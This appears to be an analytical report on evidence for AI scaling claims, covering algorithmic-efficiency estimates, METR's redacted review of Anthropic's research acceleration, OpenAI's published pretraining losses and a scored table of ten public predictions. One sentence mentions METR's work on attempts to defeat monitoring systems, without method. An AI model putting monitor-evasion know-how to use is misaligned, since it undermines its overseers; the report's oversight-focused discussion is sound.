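An analyst has to subtract the gain that ordinary improvements would have produced before crediting the rest to a new dimension. The usual measure of those improvements is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed to reach the same performance falls each year. Published estimates of that factor are about 3, about 6 (with a range from 1 to 50), and 16 to 60.

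These estimates differ enough to change the conclusion about a claim. Suppose a new model performs as well as a two-year-old recipe would with 1,000 times its original compute, and outsiders believe the new model's developer used 20 times that original amount. Something other than compute must then account for the remaining factor of 50.

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Factor left for a new dimension |
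|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 5.6 |
| 6× | 36× | 1.4 |
| 16× | 256× | none |

The model looks like strong evidence for a new dimension if the trend is a 3-fold improvement per year, but it is behind the trend if the improvement is 16-fold. The range from 1 to 50 includes both rates, and it is wide enough that a new dimension worth ten times the compute could appear or disappear depending on the rate assumed.

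The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Those derived from pretraining loss leave out RL and longer reasoning, while those derived from the scores of finished models include them. An analyst who subtracts an estimate of the second kind may therefore remove the gain that the laboratory is claiming. Better estimates of training compute would narrow the range, but analysts would still have to decide which improvements to count.

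### Two explanations for the same scores

Even if a laboratory released two models and disclosed everything about their budgets, outsiders might still be unable to tell what caused a difference in the models' performance.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Points gained, explanation 1 | Points gained, explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 16 | 4 |
| RL compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 16 |
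| Tokens per answer | 10,000 | 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 40% | 64% | 24 in total | 24 in total |

Both explanations fit the scores exactly. But if the next model has ten times as much RL compute as Model B and the same other inputs, explanation 1 predicts a score of 68% and explanation 2 predicts 80%. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even exact measurements of these scores would not show which explanation is right.

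More models would help outsiders separate the effects of different inputs only if those inputs varied separately. Laboratories tend to increase them all at once. If each model had ten times as much of every input as the one before, outsiders could separate the effects no better with twenty models than with two.

Outsiders can partly separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of better training by running both models with the same number of tokens, if the company's service allows it. Even then, the gain from longer reasoning may depend on the model. If longer reasoning adds 4 points to Model A and 12 to the better-trained Model B, the extra 8 points come from combining longer reasoning with better training, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two.

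Separating the effect of pretraining from that of RL requires the base models, which only the laboratory has. It could test the base model of each release or apply Model A's RL recipe to Model B's base. If it released the base models, outsiders could run these tests themselves, as they have with Qwen. In practice, outsiders have a harder problem than the one in the example, because they must also estimate the first three rows.

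### What reviewers with access can see

System cards, the documents that laboratories publish with new models, mostly report benchmark scores and safety tests, but they occasionally contain scaling data. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 compared agent groups of different sizes, and its card for Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's progress had sped up 1.7-fold, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the company chooses what to include, and readers can't inspect the runs behind the numbers.

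Outside reviewers can see more. METR, the group that measures time horizons, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its description of the data, which thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes at length, includes most of what this subject needs:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency and in the strength of models, for both pretraining and RL
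- training compute in many areas
- forecasts of a future model's results
- about 15 interviews with important staff

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is higher than the figure in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders could not have established this from released models and estimates of chips.

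The public version supports these conclusions much less well than the full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see that compute growth does not explain the speed-up and that METR credits most of it to researchers' use of AI, but not whether the resulting improvements came from pretraining, RL or data, or whether any of them changed the slope of a scaling curve. Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic had doubts about how to interpret the data, and that the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

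The review is still stronger evidence than a statement by Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although laboratories give it access to models. METR also contradicted Anthropic. After comparing the company's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, it said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

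Outsiders given access to a laboratory can sometimes publish their findings without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the report assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, which METR could do without publishing how the models were trained. The recent work METR lists is mostly similar safety reviews, tests of models before release and attempts to defeat monitoring systems, so most access of this kind does not extend to scaling data.

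In September 2026, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), this is separate from the METR review. Embedded evaluators could in principle watch a prediction being made and then see whether a run confirms it, which no later review can fully reconstruct. That will depend on whether their terms cover training records, and the public will learn the result only if those terms let the evaluators publish it.

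Disclosure laws cover even less of the data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute and time they used for training, and to give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. A regulator could use them to settle a dispute in which estimates of a training run's size differ tenfold. But the totals don't show how performance changed with each input, and the public doesn't receive the documents. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor who checks whether a company follows such a plan has little reason to ask for its scaling curves.

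### Why laboratories withhold scaling data

Laboratories have real reasons for secrecy. McCandlish argues that revealing exactly what drives Anthropic's speed-up would harm it commercially and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The argument is strongest for scaling curves that compare several inputs, because a competitor could use them to decide where to invest. Even the units on an axis can reveal how much a laboratory spent and what it gained.

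Publishing can also create legal problems. thezvi points out that Anthropic, which has just sold shares to the public, is in a quiet period until 14 December 2026. If the company published an important new figure, investors could ask why its prospectus had left it out.

These reasons do not cover every omission. Competitors would usually learn little about how to train a better model from the number of runs, the origin of the test questions or the harness. OpenAI decided in November 2026 to publish some of its pretraining losses, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Its decision shows that disclosure is possible, but does not prove that disclosure would do little harm to every company.

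Secrecy is weak evidence against a claim, because a laboratory that had found a valuable new dimension would have more to hide than one that had found nothing. But secrecy keeps the claim from gaining the support that publication would give it.

### A ladder of evidence

The table roughly orders public evidence by how much a reader can check. A claim can still be false when much of its evidence is checkable. A reviewer with excellent private data may know more than readers of a detailed paper on a small experiment.

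| Rung | What is available | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement | The laboratory has committed itself in public | Descriptions of agent swarms as a new scaling law |
| 2 | A chart without units | The direction of the trend | OpenAI's RL chart for o1 |
| 3 | An outside review with the main evidence redacted | A second judgment, based on private data | METR's report on Anthropic |
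| 4 | A chart with units, a formula and a description of the runs and test | The slope, and whether other curves fit as well | ByteDance's law for long runs |
| 5 | An out-of-range test by the developer | Whether the curve predicts a larger run | The Apple team's benchmark forecasts |
| 6 | Enough data for others to fit the curve again | Errors in the original analysis | Chinchilla, after Besiroglu's reconstruction |
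| 7 | An out-of-range test repeated by an independent team | Whether the result depends on the original team's choices | No known example for RL or swarms at a leading laboratory |

A laboratory can provide a version of the fifth rung without revealing its method if it gives a reviewer its forecast before a large run and lets the reviewer publish the size of the error. Anthropic has already shown METR forecasts of a future model's results, but would still need to let METR report how accurate they were.

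## What did OpenAI's published pretraining losses show?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that traces the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Until then, outside analysts had to guess how good OpenAI's base models were before any post-training. The losses suggest that the base models barely improved between 2023 and late 2025, while the company's finished models improved greatly, and that pretraining then advanced quickly in 2026.

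Pachocki published the figures to argue that developers should agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. The figures also allow a partial check on outside guesses about where OpenAI's progress came from.

### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on text that OpenAI kept out of training. The text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code has an advantage as a test because a model can't have seen it on the public web.

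Training loss normally uses natural logarithms, as ZeroEntropy explains, and the table converts the published figures to perplexity on that basis.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | – |
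| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Not named |

If the losses were calculated with base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 and GPT-4's 1.88, but the percentage changes in the loss would be the same. OpenAI also says that "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once losses fell below 0.8.

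The differences look small because they are averages per token. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from 40% to 47%. This improvement multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the later model gives the actual text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does. Pachocki prefers to describe a model as a compressor. In those terms, GPT-4 could in principle compress a million tokens of this code to about 164 kilobytes, and the later model could compress them to about 137.

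### Flat for almost three years, then steep

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). It began to improve with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model has a lower loss still. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress while the loss was flat came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

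Independent measurements of finished models support him. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's scores rose from 136.6 for o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models, in September 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is 13 points in 11 months, whereas models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. The loss doesn't reflect reasoning at all. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness of the measure, because chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

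GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025, is the exception in the flat period. thezvi puts its loss close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. Yet many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If two base models have about the same loss but one finished model is far more capable, most of the difference must come from later training, longer reasoning or qualities of the base model that this test misses. The comparison is some of the best public evidence that post-training and inference compute can add a lot at the same pretraining loss, but it doesn't show how much each adds.

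A flat loss also doesn't mean that OpenAI had stopped improving pretraining. A laboratory that finds a more efficient recipe can either lower the loss or get the same loss from a smaller model that costs less to run. OpenAI had good reasons to choose the smaller model. Transformer reports an estimate that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and expected GPT-6 to use more than either. Both fit the published losses, though loss can also fall without more compute.

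The cause of the 2026 drop in loss is less clear. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote in Pachocki's post attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The footnote adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. Research and compute have different implications for a forecast. If OpenAI mostly used more chips, the drop follows the old scaling law. If it mostly found better training methods, outsiders would need to know whether those methods gave a one-time efficiency gain or changed the slope of the scaling curve.

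### Did o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model?

The losses also bear on the inference by Kourabi and Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model. If that inference is right, better pretraining can't explain why each model did better than the one before.

The flat losses are what one would expect if the inference is right, but they don't prove it. GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, so the two must have different base models, yet GPT-4's loss is close to GPT-5.2's. Several separately trained base models could therefore have similar losses, especially if OpenAI was aiming for a certain quality at the lowest running cost.

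A middle possibility is that OpenAI kept the GPT-4o base but trained it further on newer text. The loss might then change only slightly while the model learned many new facts. Comparing what each model knows would separate these cases better than comparing their loss on code, because two models trained from scratch rarely know exactly the same obscure facts.

The weaker conclusion is still almost as useful for judging RL. Even if o1, o3 and GPT-5 had different base models, those base models were probably about equally good at predicting this code, so better pretraining is less likely to explain the gains from one release to the next.

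### Could the shape of the curve be misleading?

According to thezvi, Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Several features of the measurement could distort the curve, though not all in the same place.

A change of tokenizer may have hidden some progress around 2024. OpenAI moved from a tokenizer called cl100k to a larger one, o200k, with GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a concern that the graph may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a later model that scored 0.91 would be about 5% better than GPT-4. The tokenizer changed once, early in the flat period, so the change can't explain the steep fall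 two years later.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, a set of 10,000 independent tokens would give each score a margin of error of about 0.03. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real margin is wider, but using the same text for every model makes comparisons between them more precise. A fall of 0.15 is well outside this margin, though differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between neighbouring models might be noise.

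A small test set is more vulnerable to leaks. Programmers copy code within a company, so later training data could contain parts of the test. If a model had memorised 5% of the set and its loss on that part fell from 0.91 to 0.1, its average loss would fall by 0.04. Leaks could explain the whole fall to 0.76 only if nearly a fifth of the set had leaked. OpenAI has a strong reason to prevent leaks, since it uses the measure to make decisions.

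The age of the code could matter more. OpenAI scored GPT-3.5 on what Pachocki calls its "current" main evaluation set, so the code may be newer than the early models. If the snapshot dates from 2025, the programming libraries it uses would be missing from the training data of models trained on older text, and the loss would drop when OpenAI first trained a base model on text from 2025. The curve would be flat and then steep, even if training quality had improved at a steady rate.

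OpenAI published losses only on code, which creates a similar problem. A model's fit to one kind of text may not carry over to others, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code. If OpenAI put more code into its pretraining mix in 2026, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on law or history. Such a shift is quite likely because coding agents have become one of the main uses of these models.

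The fall in 2026 still looks real after these objections, but its size is uncertain. The effects of noise and the tokenizer are too small to explain it. Newer or more plentiful code in the training data could explain part of it, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by scoring the same base models on code written after all of them had finished training, and on several kinds of ordinary text.

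### Why the losses are not a scaling law

A scaling law relates a result to an input, and OpenAI's plot has no compute axis. Estimating the compute from the loss would require knowing the exponent and the floor, and Pachocki says that nobody knows the floor for this code.

These two numbers greatly affect the estimates in the table, which show how many times as much compute would produce the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to the later model's 0.76 under an unchanged recipe. The exponents are the low and high published values from the first section.

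| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed | Compute needed, α = 0.05 | Compute needed, α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 37× | 3.2× |
| 0.4 | 29% | 1,100× | 9.6× |
| 0.6 | 48% | 560,000× | 73× |

The answers range from about three times as much compute to more than half a million times as much, so the figures can't show whether pretraining in 2026 went faster or slower than the old scaling laws predict.

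The loss has one advantage over compute as a measure of progress, which is that it reflects how efficiently the compute was used. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally in comments quoted by thezvi, said that much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But the loss alone can't separate an efficiency gain from a larger compute budget. Publishing the loss and the compute for each base model would let outsiders tell the two apart, and a few small runs with each recipe would show whether the slope had changed.

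### Microsoft's figure and the other laboratories

Microsoft was the first company after OpenAI to publish a comparable number. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. In the same statement, which thezvi reproduces, Suleyman describes the score as similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores can be compared without conversion.

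On this measure, MAI-2 Base is about 60% of the way from GPT-4 to the model that OpenAI credits with its mathematics results. It might be slightly better than that suggests, because OpenAI's models may have trained on other parts of the company's codebase and learned its habits and internal tools, which Microsoft's model probably hasn't. Microsoft ran the test itself, and no outside group has reported repeating it.

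The comparison would be more informative if Microsoft gave MAI-2 the same kind of post-training as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two finished models then had similar abilities, that would support Pachocki's view that the loss captures most of what matters in a base model. A large difference would mean that base models with equal losses on code can still differ in ability.

Comparisons with other laboratories will be harder. Suleyman suggests that laboratories may need to report bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. Suppose one laboratory has a loss of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has 0.72 with tokens that average 3.5 bytes. The first is slightly better despite its higher loss per token, because it needs 0.289 bits per byte and the second needs 0.297. The laboratories would also need a common test set that none of them has trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely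 to give its private code to every competitor.

Anthropic and Google had not published equivalent figures when thezvi called on them to do so on 30 November. He says that Anthropic prefers to measure abilities directly. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains similar numbers but has no inside information. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind caution that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. This caution is fair, since a model can be very good at predicting text that contains mistakes, but we can't infer anything about Google's own losses from it.

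Without Anthropic's figures, outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's competitive position depends on pretraining. Willison noted in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored somewhat below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, despite the large fall in OpenAI's loss. Anthropic may have an equally good base model, or it may have made up for a weaker one with better post-training.

### What should appear between 0.68 and 0.70?

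Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. His main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and it began getting groundbreaking results after it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly.

He names no particular ability for the new range, and writes that OpenAI doesn't know what the abilities will be and may not be testing for them. This follows from his claim that nobody could have told in advance what a model would be able to do at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point more bluntly in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the axis.

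The range has no special mathematical meaning either. It includes 0.693, where perplexity is 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss, but nothing in the theory of scaling laws makes that a threshold. A better reason to expect a small further fall to matter is that the loss may be close to its floor, which is unknown. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the reducible loss, nearly as large a share as the whole fall from GPT-4 to 0.76. If the floor is zero, it removes only 9%. Pachocki assumes the floor is close when he argues that small gains near it will correspond to large leaps in ability.

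The earlier examples are weak evidence for thresholds because OpenAI matched abilities to losses after seeing both. thezvi asks how much of the link between loss and mathematical ability comes from everything improving at the same time. Post-training and inference compute usually also change when a model is upgraded.

Reasoning models, arguably the most important advance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, arrived while the loss barely changed, which is an even greater difficulty for the prediction. Pachocki answers that GPT-4 already had the underlying ability and that later training brought it out. That may be true, but o1 was released 18 months after GPT-4. If an ability can stay hidden for that long, finding nothing new at 0.69 would not count against the prediction, and a discovery two years later could still count in its favour.

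The prediction is too vague to confirm. Almost every new generation of models can do something the last one couldn't, so a new ability would be likely in this range even if the range had no significance. OpenAI could make the prediction testable by naming a set of tasks that its 0.76 model almost never completes and predicting the success rate of a model at 0.69, with the same post-training and budget per answer for both. Base models at 0.74 and 0.72, post-trained and tested in the same way, would show whether the success rate jumps near 0.70 or rises gradually as loss falls.

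## How have earlier public claims about scaling turned out?

Few public claims about scaling include a number, but Pachocki's prediction does. Of ten well-known claims from 2022 to 2026, five are too vague to score, two came true, two were partly right and one was wrong. The easiest claims to score were about a named model or a single stage of training.

### The slowdown reports of November 2024

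In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that larger models had disappointed three laboratories. The article, which NDTV republished, cited unnamed people familiar with the projects. OpenAI had finished the first round of training a model code-named Orion, which did poorly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on. Google's next version of Gemini fell short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

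The reports hold up well for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Google's internal expectations are unknown, but any trouble was brief, since Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index in March 2025.

The reports were much weaker evidence that scaling laws were failing, although many people also read them that way. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, yet its final lead over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. The scaling law predicts something similar. Compute grows fourfold between the first quarter of a run and its end, whereas each new GPT number had meant about a hundredfold increase. At an exponent of 0.05, the fourfold increase removes 7% of the reducible loss and the hundredfold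 increase removes 21%. At 0.154, the figures are 19% and 51%. Either way, Orion's gain over GPT-4 should have been roughly a third of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. The estimate is rough, because loss also drops as the learning rate falls near the end of a run, and staff were judging answers, not loss.

Reports of a slowdown gained authority that month when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). He added that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that an age of discovery had returned. In 2025 he again announced a return to research, but he placed the age of research in 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling in 2020 to 2025, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The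 two accounts contradict each other about most of the 2010s, so the labels are best read as rhetoric.

His claim of a plateau can be checked at least for OpenAI, and there it was partly right, because its models' loss stayed almost flat until the end of 2025. But a plateau means that larger training runs bring little improvement, and OpenAI may have chosen to train smaller, cheaper models instead.

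Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the reports on 14 November 2024 with a post that read, in full, "there is no wall". O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, takes this to mean that AI will keep advancing to superhuman ability and beyond. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* suggests that Altman was denying the reports' implications, though not necessarily their individual claims. Models kept improving, but nobody can say whether that confirms the post, because Altman didn't say what kind of progress he meant.

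### GPT-4.5 and the return of pretraining

OpenAI described unsupervised learning (here, pretraining) and reasoning as "two axes of intelligence" when it released GPT-4.5. The model was the test of the first axis, and its results on loss differed from its results on usefulness.

GPT-4.5 seems to have achieved the loss its developers wanted. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes team members who named predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT series. They also said that OpenAI's internal code was still their best held-out test, more than a year before OpenAI published losses on such code. GPT-4.5's loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, yet many users preferred smaller models with far more training in reasoning and coding.

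OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, when Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. Post-training needs many experiments, which cost more on a larger model, and good data, which takes time to collect. OpenAI therefore concentrated post-training on a smaller model, which became GPT-5. On this account, GPT-4.5 shows where extra compute was most useful in 2025, but is only weak evidence about whether pretraining had stopped working.

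Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, drew a stronger conclusion in his February 2025 piece *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*. His main evidence was that GPT-5 had still not appeared after people had expected it for nearly two years. He was right that OpenAI's next flagship would not come from a much larger pretraining run, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The fall in loss in 2026 is evidence against a lasting wall, but it is not decisive, because OpenAI credits both research and compute for the fall, and Marcus was writing about "pure" scaling, in which only the amount of compute changes.

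Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made a better prediction in 2025. According to Transformer, he wrote that pretraining wasn't dead, and that developers would return to it once the returns from reasoning fell to the level of those from pretraining. OpenAI's loss began to fall with GPT-5.3, in February 2026. The timing fits, but nobody outside the company knows whether McGrew's explanation is right.

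Marcus had used the same metaphor in March 2022, when he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, mocked him, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly disagreed. GPT-4 arrived a year later and was much more capable than GPT-3.5, so the claim was wrong in its ordinary sense. Marcus maintains that he was essentially right. Readers who think he meant that deep learning would remain unreliable, not that progress would stop, would call the claim too vague to judge rather than wrong.

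### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed the model's improvement to better pretraining and post-training. In a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces, he said of pretraining that the gap between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 was "as big as we've ever seen" and that there were "no walls in sight".

Vinyals didn't say what he had measured, or whether Google had increased the compute, the size of the model or the quality of the recipe. Commentators disagreed about the size. Kellogg concluded that Gemini 3 was a much larger model, while the investor Tunguz wrote that it had the same trillion parameters as Gemini 2.5, and treated this as proof that scaling still worked. Google has not published the size of either model. If Tunguz's figure is right, the improvement came from more training or a better recipe, and a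 better recipe would be an efficiency gain.

Outside tests of the finished models show a solid but not exceptional improvement. Epoch AI scores Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 on its capabilities index. The gain of 8.4 points in under eight months is a rate of about 13 points a year, slightly slower than OpenAI's rate between o1-mini and GPT-5. The pretraining gain may still have been a record for Google, since the index measures the combined effect of pretraining and everything else that changed. Google could settle this by publishing the losses of its successive base models on one fixed text.

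### From one law to four

In October 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in India that "we've now discovered a second scaling law", which was for inference. By early 2025 he listed three, for pretraining, post-training and inference, and he later added a fourth for agents.

Each item on Huang's list is a real way to spend compute, and more of it often helps. But the list lacks the exponents and tested range of the laws that Kaplan and Hoffmann published. Adding up its four items as separate trends also risks counting the same gain twice and so forecasting too much progress. If Ord is right that RL helps mainly by making longer reasoning useful, part of the gain from the post-training law is counted again under the inference law. Agents that work in parallel are also largely another way of using inference compute.

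Noam Brown of OpenAI made a narrower claim in January 2025, saying that o1 "represents a new scaling paradigm" but that OpenAI was still early in scaling it and had not reached superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, reasoning models should have kept improving without better pretraining, and they did. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's best models rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, while the company's pretraining loss barely changed.

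Brown gave a more dramatic figure in October 2024, when he told an audience that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Because this figure comes from poker, it doesn't show how much extra size and training thinking time can replace in a language model. The comparison by Snell's team with a model 14 times larger is a better guide.

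### Meta's three axes

The most detailed of the ten claims appears in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), which presents three scaling axes for the company's new model: pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at answer time. It ends by claiming that Meta is on a "predictable and efficient scaling trajectory".

Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and concluded that its new pretraining recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, for the same performance. A tenfold efficiency gain is within the normal range, because Llama 4 Maverick came out a year earlier and published estimates of ordinary algorithmic progress run from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

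For reinforcement learning, Cheng's team cites Meta's training scores. Alongside them, Meta published a chart that shows accuracy rising smoothly on tasks the model had not seen in training, which is better evidence than the training scores. But the chart plots accuracy against training steps, and the compute used per step can vary. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on some tests the model's answers grew longer, then much shorter, then longer again. The curve could therefore look quite different if plotted against compute.

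Meta has not shown a test of its scaling trend outside the range used to fit it, which a claim of "predictable" scaling requires. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta also withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, so nobody else can repeat the comparison with Llama. Muse Spark's fourth place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside ranking, shows that Meta built a competitive model. In July, according to Fortune (2026), version 1.1 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding measure. Neither result tests the scaling claim, because a laboratory's models can improve steadily with scale and still trail its competitors' models.

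### The scored record

The table lists the ten claims by date. "Too vague" covers claims that include nothing measurable and claims that can't be checked without unpublished figures.

| Speaker and date | Claim | What would have confirmed it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Little improvement in the next large models | GPT-4 was a large improvement | Refuted |
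| Huang, from October 2024 | There is a second scaling law, later three and then four | A curve for each law that predicts larger runs | More of each input often helps, but Huang gave no curves | Too vague |
| Laboratory staff, November 2024 | New models at three laboratories fell short | Weak or cancelled releases | GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and Claude 3.5 Opus never appeared | Borne out |
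| Sutskever, November 2024 and 2025 | Pretraining gains have plateaued, and research matters again | Flat loss despite larger runs | OpenAI's loss was almost flat until December 2025, then fell | Partly right |
| Altman, November 2024 | There is no wall | He named no measure or date | Models improved, mostly through reasoning at first | Too vague |
| Brown, January 2025 | o1 is a new scaling paradigm at an early stage | Large further gains without better pretraining | OpenAI's models improved throughout 2025 | Borne out |
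| Marcus, February 2025 | OpenAI's pure scaling has hit a wall | No further gains from larger pretraining runs | GPT-5 used less pretraining compute, but loss fell in 2026 | Partly right |
| LeCun, 2025 | Scaling language models alone won't reach human-level AI | An agreed test of "human-level" and a deadline | Developers now combine scaling with other methods | Too vague |
| Vinyals, November 2025 | Gemini 3's pretraining gain equals Google's largest | Losses for successive base models | Google published none | Too vague |
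| Meta, April 2026 | Muse Spark scales predictably on three axes | A successful forecast of a larger run | Meta published no such test | Too vague |

Five of the ten claims are in the last group, and four of those five are optimistic. This doesn't necessarily favour the sceptics, because most of the scoreable claims about a slowdown concerned particular models or pretraining alone, which are easier to check than the future of AI.

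This sample was chosen by hand from claims that attracted attention, which cautious statements seldom do, so it can't give a reliable hit rate for either side. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share of claims too vague to score could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Some verdicts also depend on interpretation. For example, anyone who reads Altman's post as a prediction that AI would keep improving will count it as correct.

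### What the speakers stood to gain

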